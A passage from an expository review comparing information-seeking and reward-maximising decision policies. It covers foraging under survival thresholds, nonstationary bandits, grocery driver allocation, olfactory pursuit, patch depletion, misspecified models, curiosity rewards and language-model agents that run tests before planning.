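Mochizuki and colleagues then asked whether the same tendency appears when there is no target. Their participants chose repeatedly between a sure 10 points and a gamble, without knowing that the gambles came in rich and poor blocks. They accepted the same gambles more often in a poor block than in a rich one. In a simulation with a survival requirement of 850 to 1,150 points over 60 trials, the best strategy for survival involved more risk as the requirement rose or the environment became poorer. Ignoring risk always earned the highest mean reward.

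The experiment fits the theory but does not establish it. As the researchers acknowledge, a 50% chance of winning may simply look better among 40% chances than among 60% ones. Participants' changing attitudes to risk could also be reproduced without taking into account the points they had already accumulated, although those points should determine how much more they need.

People may also value information and low risk even without any threshold. In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) gave participants a fixed budget of coins for sampling fruit suppliers before a series of purchases. Participants varied their spending between purchases more than a reward-maximiser would. A model that included preferences for information, low risk and varied behaviour, as well as reward, could account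 for this. Departing from the best policy only modestly affected participants' performance.

The doubts about animals do not weaken the argument for a designed agent. A designer who knows the requirement can calculate the probabilities of meeting it, and the calculation does not depend on how birds behave.

### Longer runs

Chance matters less in runs longer than ten steps. The mean total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the standard deviation grows only as √T because good and bad luck partly cancel. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, κ, therefore grows as √T. A forager using policy A has a κ of 1.29 over ten steps and 4.1 over 100, although it behaves the same way in both. A value of κ means little unless the length of the run is known, and Barendregt and colleagues report theirs for ten steps only. Luck cancels in this way only when rewards are added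 together. When winnings are reinvested, as in Kelly betting, the relative spread of the capital grows with time.

In a long enough run, an agent's mean reward almost entirely determines whether it meets a requirement. Policy A earns 25 per step and policy B about 19, so A meets a requirement of 22 per step over 1,000 steps about 94% of the time, and B less than 1%. The cost at which A's κ overtakes B's also rises, from 7.3 per step over ten steps to about 11.4 in a long run, because B then loses little reward to a trial left unfinished at the end.

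An agent that must meet a requirement every day still faces this problem, however long it lives. Over 100 steps, policy A ends with a net loss in about one run in 26,000. If those steps are split into ten days and a single losing day is fatal, the forager survives all ten days only 34% of the time with A, compared with 77% with B. The relevant length is the time over which good luck can still make up for bad, which is one day for Stephens's bird.

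More steps do not reduce across-environment spread. Suppose samples are right 60% of the time in half of all environments and 90% in the other half, and the forager stays in one environment for the whole run. Policy A then earns 10 per step in the poor environments and 40 in the good ones. The variance of its reward rate over all runs is

225 + 3,300 ÷ T

The first term is the variance between the two mean rates, which stays the same however long the forager continues. The second is the average run-to-run variance, which disappears as T grows. The table shows the effect on κ, with approximate values for B in the longer runs.

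| Number of steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, samples always 75% right | 1.29 | 4.1 | 13 | none |
| Policy B, samples always 75% right | 1.63 | 5.5 | 17 | none |
| Policy A, samples 60% or 90% right | 1.06 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| Policy B, samples 60% or 90% right | 1.18 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.78 |

Over a long run in one known environment, B's κ is about 35% higher than A's. When the environment differs from run to run, the advantage shrinks to about 7%, because careful sampling protects the forager from unlucky samples but helps little in an environment where every sample is poor.

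## Whether information lasts and leads towards the reward

Accurate information may not increase a forager's reward if the patches change before the forager can use it, or if the forager has to give up good food to get it. Neither problem is severe in the two-choice task where infomax had the higher κ, because the better patch stays the same throughout a trial and a forager that samples can still choose either patch on the next step. When information goes out of date quickly or must be gathered away from the reward, an information-seeking policy can lose a lot of reward without becoming any more consistent.

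### How long an observation stays true

In the extreme case, nothing learned now helps later. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026) give a two-armed example in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*. In every round, a new coin toss decides whether the first and second arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3 and 0.4. An agent that always chooses the first arm earns 0.35 per round on average. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each arm with the probability that it is best, chooses both equally often and earns 0.325. A method that weighs expected reward against information about the current best arm earns 0.329.

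Most environments lie between this one and a world that never changes. Suppose the better of two patches becomes the worse one with probability ε from one step to the next. Looking takes one step and always shows which patch is better. Choosing a patch earns 100 if it is the better one and −100 if it is the worse one, but the forager gets no feedback. If the forager keeps choosing the patch it last saw to be better, its expected reward k steps after the look is 100(1 − 2ε)ᵏ.

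| Chance of a swap per step (ε) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward one step after a look | 0 | 40 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Total from relying on one look for ever | 0 | 67 | 400 | 1,900 | no limit |
| Best time to look again | never | every 2 steps | every 4 steps | every 7 steps | never, after the first |
| Mean reward per step | 0 | 20 | 49 | 72 | close to 100 |

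As the world becomes more persistent, each look is worth more but the forager needs fewer of them. This may explain a result in *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026), where the agent can probe a hidden state that switches over time. Probing helped most when the best arm changed often enough to make timely updates valuable, provided the agent's summaries of its data were still current. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) had earlier used the term "information durability" for how long information stays useful. Its method accounts for durability and consistently beat Thompson sampling in simulations.

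Persistence also determines how early it is worth starting to observe. In *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, Shaiderman and Solan (2026) study an observer who must guess a changing state on a fixed future day. On each earlier day, the observer names one state and learns whether it is the current one. If the process has settled into its long-run pattern, starting earlier never makes the final guess less accurate, but the benefit soon runs out. In one four-state example, the final guess is right 40% of the time with no earlier observations, 48.9% with one and 50.0% with two, and further observations add nothing.

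The result changes if the observer begins with unusually good knowledge. Suppose it knows today's state, and the state changes with probability 0.3 each day. A guess about today's state is certain to be right, but a guess about tomorrow's is right only 70% of the time, even with another observation today. Shaiderman and Solan show that a longer period of observation can lower the final reward, because it also delays the decision.

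The information must also concern the state that will matter later. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a six-armed bandit problem lasting 100 rounds. For the first 50, one of the first five arms gives an average reward of 0.9 and the other four give 0.4. The sixth is never the best, but its average reward reveals which arm will be best in the last 50 rounds, when the best arm gives 3.0 and the rest give 0.5. Methods that seek information only about the current best arm have no reason to explore the sixth.

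Trying the sixth arm loses 0.4 on average compared with the best available arm. Four tries therefore lose 1.6 and, given the noise in the payments, identify the arm that will later be best about 87% of the time. An agent that had to find that arm by trying the arms one by one would choose a wrong arm 2.5 times on average and lose about 6.25. Song and colleagues' method adds to the expected reward a bonus for information about which arms will be best in future. In their simulations, it beat versions that used only the reward term or only the information term.

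### Hidden demand at 27 grocery stores

*Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (Gerum, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of lasting information using real demand data from SuperGlovo, a Spanish service that delivers groceries from small warehouses, usually within 15 to 30 minutes. Each hour, a store must decide how many drivers to use before it knows how many orders will arrive. A driver can deliver two orders an hour, and undelivered orders carry over to the next hour with a penalty.

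The hidden state is the store's demand regime. In the three regimes the researchers estimated, demand runs about 42% below, 22% below or 18% above the usual level for that hour and day. A regime tends to last for several hours, so a busy hour is evidence that the next will also be busy. The researchers fitted the model to the first 80% of the dates and compared three policies on the rest:

- The myopic policy plans one hour at a time from the calendar average and ignores the backlog.
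- The fixed-belief policy plans for the backlog, but returns to the long-run probabilities of the regimes every hour.
- The full policy plans for the backlog and updates its belief after every hour's orders.

Across the 27 stores, the myopic policy lost $3.21 million, the fixed-belief policy earned $1.73 million and the full policy earned $1.92 million. Updating the belief added about $188,000, or 10.9%. These profits are simulated, using real orders and approximate prices and wages that the company's operations team had checked. Planning for the backlog added about 26 times as much as updating the belief, but the myopic policy is easy to beat, since a manager who could see the queue would call in more drivers.

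The gain from updating averaged about $7,000 per store but varied widely. It was positive at 25 stores, and the losses at the other two were within the noise of the evaluation. The store with the most persistent regimes gained $41,000, which was more than a fifth of the total gain and 49% of what that store earned under the full policy. Gerum and colleagues measured persistence by the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of regime changes, which corresponds to 1 − 2ε in the two-patch example. Knowledge of the current regime fades by this factor each hour. The rank correlation between the eigenvalue and a store's gain was 0.58. A firm can estimate persistence from past orders and so predict which stores are likely to benefit.

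At four stores, the fixed-belief policy earned up to $27,000 less than the myopic one. It planned several hours ahead on the assumption that demand would return to its average immediately, but the regime persisted, and planning ahead made the wrong forecast more harmful. With belief updating, the planner earned more than the myopic policy at every store.

Even when a store's regime is fairly persistent, a policy cannot obtain much of the gain that would come from knowing it. For a store where knowledge of the regime has a half-life of about 2.6 hours, Gerum and colleagues simulated days on which they knew the true regime. Knowing the current regime would have added about 20% to the fixed-belief policy's reward, and knowing the previous hour's regime about 12%. Updating from orders alone added about 8%. The one-hour delay therefore removed about two-fifths of the value of knowing the regime,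 and the noise in the orders removed a third of what was left.

The store never has to give up any reward for this information, because it sees every order however many drivers it has called in. Every staffing policy therefore has the same information gain, and a pure information-seeker would have no reason to prefer one. The study shows how persistence affects the value of information, but it does not test a policy that has to act to obtain it.

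### Chasing a moving source of smell

Infotaxis, an information-seeking policy, does well against fixed sources. In *Olfactory pursuit*, Carbone, Piro and colleagues (2026) found that against a moving target it was close to the best policy when the target turned often, but no better than a random search when the target rarely turned, even though knowledge of the target's direction stays useful for longer in that case.

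The searcher and the target move at one cell per step on a 51-by-51 grid whose opposite edges join. The target goes north, south, east or west for an average of τ steps, its persistence time, then stops briefly and picks a new direction. The searcher smells the target with a probability that falls with distance, and catches it by coming within one cell, diagonals included. Every search starts with a detection, so the target usually starts nearby. The searcher knows the rules of the target's motion and keeps a belief over the target's position and velocity, which together have about 13,000 possible values.

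The target wanders much farther when its persistence, τ, is high. Under the model's rules, a target with a persistence of 2 typically ends up about 12 cells from its starting point after 100 steps, while one with a persistence of 25 would end up about 60 cells away on an unbounded grid. Searching for a target with short persistence is therefore much like searching for a fixed source.

Carbone and colleagues ran 10,000 searches for each setting and compared the mean times with those of a quasi-optimal policy. The quasi-optimal searcher took longest at intermediate persistence, because a very persistent target is easy to intercept. The infotactic searcher fell behind as persistence increased, until it did about as well as a random walker that ignored the smell.

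A searcher resolves its last uncertainty about a fixed source's position by reaching it, so seeking information leads to the source. With a moving target, a searcher can keep gaining information without catching the target. Suppose the target is 10 cells east and 10 cells south of the searcher and is heading north at the searcher's speed. A searcher that expects it to hold its course should walk 10 cells east and meet it there. One that heads for the target's present position, or follows its trail, will end up behind a target moving just as fast. The infotaxis rule does not favour the meeting point. Carbone and colleagues note that a purely exploring searcher may follow the trail indefinitely without moving to intercept the target.

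Their remedy is a hybrid rule, which chooses the action a with the highest value of

w Q(a) − (1 − w) H(b | a)

Here H(b | a) is the expected entropy of the belief after the action. To calculate Q(a), the planner first solves the easier problem in which the target's position and velocity are observable, then averages the value of each action over the belief. QMDP, the greedy policy that did poorly against a fixed source in wind, calculates action values the same way. Setting w = 0 gives infotaxis, and w = 1 gives the greedy policy.

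At long persistence the best weight was 0.9, and the hybrid improved on the mean search time of infotaxis by about 70%. The small information term still helped, since the purely greedy policy was slower. At short persistence the best weight was lower and the improvement much smaller. With the best weight for each setting, the hybrid stayed close to the quasi-optimal policy, with a noticeable gap only around a persistence of 5. The researchers chose each weight by its results in simulation, and infotaxis was one of the options, so the hybrid could hardly do worse than infotaxis, but this selection cannot account for a 70% improvement.

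Q and H have different units, so a weight of 0.9 does not mean that information has a tenth of the influence. Catching the target has a value of 1, discounted by 5% for each step it takes. At w = 0.9, one bit is worth a ninth of a capture. For a searcher 10 steps from catching the target, gaining one bit is about as good as being three steps closer.

The results for consistency are less complete. Carbone and colleagues plotted the share of searches still running after a given time, at persistences of 2 and 25, and presented the curves as further evidence for the hybrid, but they did not report a standard deviation or a tail average. A rough argument suggests that infotaxis also has the wider spread of search times at long persistence. A random search has about the same chance of success at every step, so the standard deviation of its search time is about equal to the mean. If infotaxis behaves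 like a random search and the hybrid's mean is 70% lower, the hybrid's standard deviation would have to be more than three times its own mean to match that of infotaxis. Against fixed sources in two dimensions, the standard deviation for infotaxis was never more than 1.9 times its mean.

In a second test, the target could move in any direction and left a drifting trail of odour particles, and the searcher had only approximate models of the motion and the trail. When persistence was not too long, the hybrid was about 25% faster than infotaxis, with a best weight near 0.5 and similar results for nearby weights. At long persistence, the performance of both approached that of random search. The searcher's grid-based model represented steady diagonal motion as a series of moves and stops, so the searcher could not tell that the target was holding its course and could not use that persistence to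 find it.

### Staying to learn and leaving to learn

An information-seeker can lose reward by staying too long or by leaving too soon, depending on what information it seeks. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) studies a forager that eats items of food one at a time. A patch with m items left yields food at rate ρm, so each item takes longer to find than the one before. The forager can leave at any time, but reaching a new patch takes time τ.

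In the first case, all patches are alike, but the forager does not know how many items they start with. The reward-seeker leaves when the remaining food is too sparse to be worth the wait, while the information-seeker leaves when its estimate of the original number is precise enough. With ten items per patch and ρ = 0.1, the reward-seeker typically stays for 3.5 units of time when travel takes 0.5, and for 8.2 when travel takes 4. The information-seeker stays for about 31 with either travel time, and has usually eaten everything by then.

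Kilpatrick and El Hady explain the difference with patches that hold either one item or two. The forager initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If it has found one item after a total time t in the patch, the odds that patches hold two are 2e^(−ρt). The factor of 2 arises because a patch with two items yields its first twice as quickly, and the exponential reflects the time spent without finding another.

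Let p be the probability that a second item remains. Staying then yields food at a rate of ρp and information at a rate of ρp × log₂(1/p) bits. As p falls, each unit of expected food comes with more information, so the information runs out more slowly than the food. The table gives both rates at ρ = 1, along with those on arrival at a fresh patch.

| Time in the patch | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
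| Chance that a second item remains | 62% | 42% | 21% | 9% |
| Food per unit of time, staying | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Food per unit of time, fresh patch | 1.62 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Bits per unit of time, staying | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Bits per unit of time, fresh patch | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

If travel took no time, a reward-seeker should leave a patch as soon as it had found one item, because a fresh patch is certain to hold another. An information-seeker should stay, because a second item in the same patch would show that patches hold two, whereas the first item in a fresh patch offers a clue only through its timing. Kilpatrick and El Hady find that the information-seeker never gives up on a patch before the reward-seeker does, whatever the travel time, and that the difference is largest when travel takes almost no time.

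They do not compare the spread of the two foragers' rewards, but we can calculate it for patches of ten items if each forager follows a fixed rule. One forager leaves after eating the number of items that maximises mean reward. The other eats all ten, which is close to what the information-seeker does. We calculate rates over 1,000 units of time.

| | Travel 0.5, eat 3 | Travel 0.5, eat 10 | Travel 4, eat 6 | Travel 4, eat 10 |
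|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time in a patch | 3.4 | 29.3 | 8.5 | 29.3 |
| Mean food per unit of time | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| κ | 32 | 14 | 31 | 15 |

Eating every item in a patch cuts the mean by more than half when travel is short and does not reduce the spread. When travel is long, it lowers the mean and increases the spread. The wait for the last item averages 10 units of time and varies widely from patch to patch. Infomax's extra samples made its next choice more likely to be right, but extra time in a nearly empty patch does not improve the next choice.

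In the second case, the forager knows how much rich and poor patches yield but not what share of patches are rich. Each patch's type is a single observation of that share, and staying longer doesn't add another. The information-seeker therefore leaves rich patches earlier than the reward-seeker, to sample more patches. Kilpatrick and El Hady model the information-seeker as a reward-seeker that also receives a bonus for the information the next patch will bring. It leaves when the current yield falls below the long-run average plus this bonus.

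The bonus shrinks with experience. For a forager that starts with no idea what share of patches are rich, the type of the first patch gives 0.28 bits of information about that share. After ten patches, five of them rich, the next gives only 0.06 bits. In the simulations, the information-seeker gradually stayed longer in rich patches, but over 12 patches it never stayed as long as the reward-seeker. The length of the reward-seeker's visits to rich patches varied by less than 5%.

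A forager that leaves very early may not learn which type of patch it is in. Under Kilpatrick and El Hady's formula, a visit that leaves the forager 75% sure of the type is worth a quarter as much as one that leaves it certain. The choice of information measure also affects when the forager leaves. When all patches are alike, a forager that maximises its rate of entropy reduction never leaves even an empty patch, because continuing to find no food still gives it information, whereas one that aims to reach a set precision as soon as possible leaves once the food is gone.

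Foragers that estimated patch yields more precisely also gained little extra food. Kilpatrick and El Hady gave foragers four different starting beliefs about the yield of patches. After one patch, the errors in their estimates differed by a factor of up to 21, but no starting belief reduced long-run intake by more than 4.4%. The foragers corrected poor starting beliefs within a few items, and they lost little food by leaving a patch slightly too early or too late.

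### Patches that grow back

So far, the forager has moved to a fresh patch each time it left one. Kilpatrick and El Hady also consider a fixed set of patches that recover after each visit. The forager knows where these patches are but not how many are rich.

A reward-seeking forager chooses between returning to a rich patch it knows and trying an untried one. Suppose poor patches yield half as much as rich ones, and the forager thinks an untried patch is equally likely to be either. The untried patch is then worth 75% of a full rich patch, so the forager will return to a known rich patch once it has recovered to more than 75% of its full yield. When patches recover faster, this happens sooner and the forager explores less. At slow recovery rates it visits the whole area, at moderate rates it rotates among the rich patches, and at fast rates it settles on two of them.

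With ten patches, three of them rich, a reward-seeker in a fast-recovering environment can discover as little as 27.5% of the area on average, because it stops exploring once it finds a rich patch, which takes an average of 2.75 visits. It learns the yield of the few patches it visits precisely but never finds out how many of the others are rich. The information-seeker visits every patch at any recovery rate, so it learns about the whole area.

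That knowledge would be useful if rich patches could turn poor, but in this model they never do. Once the reward-seeker has enough rich patches to rotate among, a complete map would rarely change where it goes next. Kilpatrick and El Hady compare what the two foragers learn here, not how much they eat. They also found that when the length of each visit varied at random, the reward-seeker's patches recovered unevenly, which sometimes sent it to an untried one. This raised the share of the area it discovered by 2 to 19 percentage points.

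## Wrong models and learned policies

An exact reward-maximiser is sure to earn the highest mean reward only if its model of the world is right. An agent that gathers more information than the plan calls for can earn more if sensor readings depend on one another more than the planner assumes, or if it has to learn its policy by trial and error.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that in the Tiger problem each listen is still right 85% of the time, but half of the listens after the first repeat what the agent heard before. An agent that treats every listen as fresh evidence becomes overconfident. After two listens that point to the same door, it believes the tiger is there with probability 97%, but the true figure is 90%. Opening the other door is therefore worth −0.9 on average, not the 6.7 the agent expects. The table compares four rules in the version of the game that ends when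 the agent first opens a door.

| Lead required before opening | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward the agent expects | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Actual chance of finding the tiger | 11.4% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Actual mean reward | −4.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

With the wrong model, the planner chooses a lead of three and loses an average of 2.5 per game. Listening longer, until the lead is five, looks wasteful under that model, but it has the smallest average loss of the four leads and reduces the standard deviation from about 30 to about 20.

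### Search in simulated turbulence

Odour in turbulent air travels in filaments and puffs, so a searcher that has just smelled something is likely to smell it again. The searchers described so far ignore this and treat each detection as independent, given the position of the source. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, tested how much that assumption harms the search. They simulated the equations of fluid motion with millions of drifting particles, at five steady wind speeds, including zero, and had searchers look for the source on a slice of the flow divided into about 3,250 cells. Each searcher knew the correct probability of a detection at every position, and its only error was to ignore the dependence between detections.

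They also worked out how much the dependence slows a searcher that stands still. If successive observations have a correlation of ρ, and each depends only on the one before, the dependence can multiply the time needed to locate the source to a given precision by up to (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ). This factor is 3 at a correlation of 0.5, as in the Tiger example, and 19 at 0.9.

The researchers compared a quasi-optimal policy, computed as though detections were independent, with a family of policies based on space-aware infotaxis. A parameter between 0 and 1 shifts these policies from pure infotaxis to heading straight for the likely source, and the researchers report results for the best-performing value. In a steady wind, the quasi-optimal policy generally had the shorter mean search time, even though its model was wrong and the infotaxis-based policies were tuned. The exceptions occurred when the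 plume changed so slowly that successive detections were strongly dependent.

The ranking reversed without wind. Space-aware infotaxis beat the quasi-optimal policy by a considerable margin at all five speeds of the plume relative to the searcher, and pure infotaxis was the best member of the family at three of them. In still conditions nothing sweeps the odour past the searcher, so the dependence is strongest and the belief is least reliable. A policy that relies heavily on its belief then does worse than one that keeps gathering information. Heinonen and colleagues note that their earlier work also found infotaxis best when the searcher's model was badly wrong.

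Correcting the planner's model to account for the dependence between successive detections typically cut its search time beyond the direct route by 5–15%. In a few cases searches took longer, because the more accurate model made the problem harder to solve. Without wind, the corrected planner still performed worse than space-aware infotaxis. The same correction made space-aware infotaxis markedly worse.

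The wrong model can also make extra observations harmful, even when they take no extra time. In one experiment, the searcher moved at a fixed speed but could sniff more than once per move. When detections were truly independent, more sniffs always helped. In the simulated plumes, search was fastest at one sniff per move, and the share of failed searches rose steeply beyond that. Several dependent sniffs can make the searcher nearly certain that the source is in the wrong place, and it may then walk into an area where it smells almost nothing and stay there.

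These are results about means, and the means include failures in an unusual way. A search that had not ended after 2,500 steps counted as a failure, and the researchers rescaled every search time T to

(1 − 0.999ᵀ) ÷ 0.001

so that a search of 100 steps counts as 95 and a failure as 1,000. One extra failure in every hundred searches therefore raises the mean by less than 10. The rescaled mean cannot show whether a policy was slower or failed more often. The researchers plotted failure rates only for the quasi-optimal policy, and they did not report the standard deviation of search times, so the reversal without a wind is a finding about mean performance.

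*Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence* (Piro, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates for groups of searchers that pool their observations. Without wind, groups using space-aware infotaxis got lost in about 14% of searches, and adding members did not reduce that share. In mixed groups, some members followed infotaxis and the rest were greedy, heading for the likely source. As these groups grew from two members to ten, the mean search time fell to a third and almost none got lost. The best group of ten had nine infotactic members and one greedy member, and the greedy member reached the source first in 28% of searches.

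The means in that study cover only successful searches, so they omit the uniform groups' worst results and understate the advantage of mixing policies. The advantage shrank when the researchers generated detections from the searchers' own model, which supports their explanation that members with different policies spread out more and so collect less duplicated evidence.

### How much drift a policy can tolerate

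A designer who cannot correct the model can at least ask how wrong it may be before a policy becomes unacceptable. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, start from a finished policy and a limit on how much expected reward it may lose. They then look for the largest δ such that the policy stays within the limit even if every observation probability is off by up to δ, in the most harmful combination. (They do not allow the sensor to produce observations that the model rules out.)

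The worst-case reward never rises as δ grows, because a larger δ gives an imagined adversary more options. The algorithm can therefore test the midpoint of a range, keep the half that contains the limit, and repeat. Ten tests locate the limit to within 0.001. Each test needs a worst-case calculation, and its difficulty depends on whether the error is the same throughout the run or can change with the agent's history.

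One example is a rover that must decide whether to cross a sandy corridor. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It takes noisy measurements of size and then texture. Suppose the sand is large and angular. A sensor that reports "smooth" too often will send the rover into the sand if the rover has measured the grains as large, but keep it out if it has measured them as small. A fixed error therefore hurts in one case and helps in the other, while an error that varies with the history can hurt in both. The δ for varying errors is never larger than the δ for fixed ones and can be computed in polynomial time, so it can serve as a quick, conservative estimate of the δ for fixed errors.

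In the single-door Tiger game with independent listens, an agent that opens at a lead of two has a positive mean reward until listening accuracy falls from 85% to about 79.3%, a δ of 0.057. δ is 0.106 for a lead of three and 0.114 for a lead of four. Raising the lead from two to three therefore nearly doubles the error that the policy can tolerate, while raising it to four adds little. Some extra information-gathering thus protects against a sensor that is worse than the designer believes. However, δ is based on expected reward, so a higher δ does not guarantee that rewards vary less between runs.

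### Why trial and error may never discover exploration

Often the agent has no model to plan with and learns by repeating whatever has brought it reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train an agent on many environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. An agent trained on total reward may settle on never exploring, even though this training should teach it to explore whenever doing so would increase its total reward.

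Suppose the agent has ten steps in each environment. A familiar patch always gives a reward of 2 per step, while an unfamiliar one gives 10 per step in 20% of environments and −10 in the rest. An agent that never leaves the familiar patch earns 20. The best policy tries the unfamiliar patch once, stays if it is good, and otherwise returns to the familiar one. It earns 100 in the good environments and −10 + 9 × 2 = 8 in the others, for a mean of 26.4.

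An agent early in training has not yet learned to stay in a good patch. If it tries the unfamiliar patch and always goes back, it earns −6 + 18 = 12 on average, which is less than it earns by not trying, so it learns to stop trying. If it stays in a good patch with probability u, its mean is 12 + 14.4u, and trying beats not trying only when u is above 56%. An agent that has stopped trying cannot reach that threshold, because it gets no practice at staying. It fails for this reason even though it counts every later reward in full, unlike the short-sighted rewardmax forager that never samples.

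Evan Liu and colleagues described this chicken-and-egg problem in 2021 and proposed a method called DREAM, which trains the two skills separately. During training, an exploiting policy receives a description of its environment, compressed to keep only what helps it earn reward. An exploring policy then learns to recover that information, so it isn't trained to collect facts the task doesn't require. DREAM gives the agent an exploration episode in which reward doesn't count, so it doesn't address how much reward an agent should give up to explore.

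First-Explore (Norman and Clune, 2023) covers the case where reward earned while exploring counts towards the total. One policy learns to explore and is trained on how much its findings improve the later results of a second policy, which learns only to exploit. After training, the designer chooses the number of exploratory episodes that gives the highest total reward. In the two-patch example, with each step standing for an episode, the explorer would try the unfamiliar patch because the expected loss of 6 doesn't affect its training signal. The designer would include that trial only if the agent had more than six steps, since with exactly six it earns 12 with or without the trial.

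Separating the policies helps an agent find the one with the higher mean reward, which may be less consistent. Staying in the familiar patch gives a reward with no spread, while trying the other patch first has a standard deviation of 36.8 and a robustness ratio of only 0.72. Both methods optimise mean reward without penalising spread.

### Six kinds of curiosity

An agent that gathers information for its own sake also needs a measure of information, and the best measure depends on the environment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents that each sought one of six intrinsic rewards. Four of these rewards also appeared in the example of the machine with an alarm: novelty (a count-based reward), surprise, empowerment and information gain. Here, though, the information concerns where the agent's actions lead. The other two are maximum occupancy, which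 favours unlikely transitions and varied behaviour, and successor-predecessor exploration, which favours rare states and those that connect isolated regions.

The agents could see which state they were in but did not know where their actions would lead. The researchers generated mazes with several kinds of room, including "sink" rooms, which are easy to enter and hard to leave, and "stochastic" rooms, where actions have partly random results. They varied the layout to create 135 classes of environment, with 100 mazes in each, and measured how long the agents took to reach an external reward.

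Information gain did best when the reward was present from the start, and also when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where. Novelty did best when the reward appeared late and without notice, because agents that seek novelty keep returning to every part of the maze. A mixture weighted three-quarters to information gain and one-quarter to novelty was close to the best in all three cases. Novelty can make a perfect maximiser collect worse evidence, but in these mazes a small amount of it corrected a practical fault. Agents that seek information gain try every action, so they keep falling into the sinks.

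The rankings changed sharply with the layout. In a maze with many sink connections and a single long path, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering new states. When the path branched often, novelty became one of the worst. A novelty-seeker may prefer a known route to a rare state over an action it has never tried, and so miss whole branches. Surprise-seekers spent much of their time in the stochastic rooms.

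This evidence concerns spread across environments, not between runs, because the researchers plotted only one average score for each class of environment. The mixture's scores were close to the best in almost every class. But the researchers scaled each class so that the best of the six rewards scored 0 and the worst 1, which hides how large the differences were in steps. All the agents used only curiosity rewards, so the study ranks information objectives against one another, not against reward-maximisation.

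### Language models told to test before they act

Agents built on language models usually read a description of the task and write out their next actions, without an explicit belief or a computed plan. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, added a separate step for gathering information. Their agent, InfoSeeker, first receives an instruction that tells it to check its understanding of the environment and includes the words "do not try to achieve the goal". It runs tests, summarises the results, and only then writes a plan for the task. If the plan fails, it designs new tests to find out why.

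The tasks come in basic and perturbed versions. In the perturbed ones, a robot arm misses every commanded position by the same distance, a mobile robot moves right when told to go left, paint tubes have the wrong labels or the mixing container is already dirty, and a block-stacking agent does not know what it is holding. An agent succeeds if it finishes within 100 steps, including those it uses for tests. The table shows success rates in the perturbed versions for InfoSeeker and the best of four rival methods on each task.

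| | InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best rival, Gemini 2.0 Flash | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best rival, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Robot navigation | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Wrong paint labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| One stack of blocks | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Several stacks of blocks | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

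InfoSeeker had the higher rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. Fang and Ke's abstract reports a gain of 74 percentage points, which comes from the robot arm with one model. With the other model, the gain was 10 points. With several stacks, InfoSeeker lost to its best rival. The researchers found that its main fault there was drawing wrong conclusions from its tests and basing its plans on them.

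Three controls on single tasks suggest that the tests themselves caused the improvement. Telling the rival agents that they might have misunderstood the environment raised their best success rate on the single perturbed stack only from 22% to 28%, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. On the same task with a longer limit, a plain planner succeeded 42% of the time after 310 steps. Adding an instruction to seek information raised this to 82%, while adding only the summarising step made little difference. With both, the agent succeeded 72% of the time in 135 steps, about half as many as with the instruction alone. In the paint task, showing a plain planner examples of InfoSeeker's successful runs did not teach it to detect wrong labels.

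Fang and Ke report only success rates. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which would fit 50 trials per setting and a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The rates give some indication of how much success varies across environments. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker's success rate on the robot arm fell from 100% to 80% when the controller was faulty, while its strongest rival's fell from 100% to 6%. The rates do not show whether InfoSeeker behaves more consistently over repeats of the same trial.

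*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates the two phases more completely. Its agents explore for a fixed number of steps without knowing the goal, then write a summary of how the environment works to use in the task. This number is simple to set, but it is too large for a familiar environment and too small for one with many surprises.

### Too little looking, or the wrong amount

By default, language-model agents tend to commit to one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two peers, one of them better at the work, in each of 30 runs. A standard bandit algorithm settled on the better peer in most runs while still trying the other occasionally. The language models fixed on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one.

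This is direct evidence of how much results vary between runs, which an average would hide. An agent that settles on one peer in each run, and on the better one in half its runs, chooses the better peer 25 times on average, with a standard deviation of 25. An agent that chooses by coin toss every round has the same average but a standard deviation of only 3.5. In this case, too little exploration lowers the mean and also makes results less consistent, because they depend on luck in the first few rounds.

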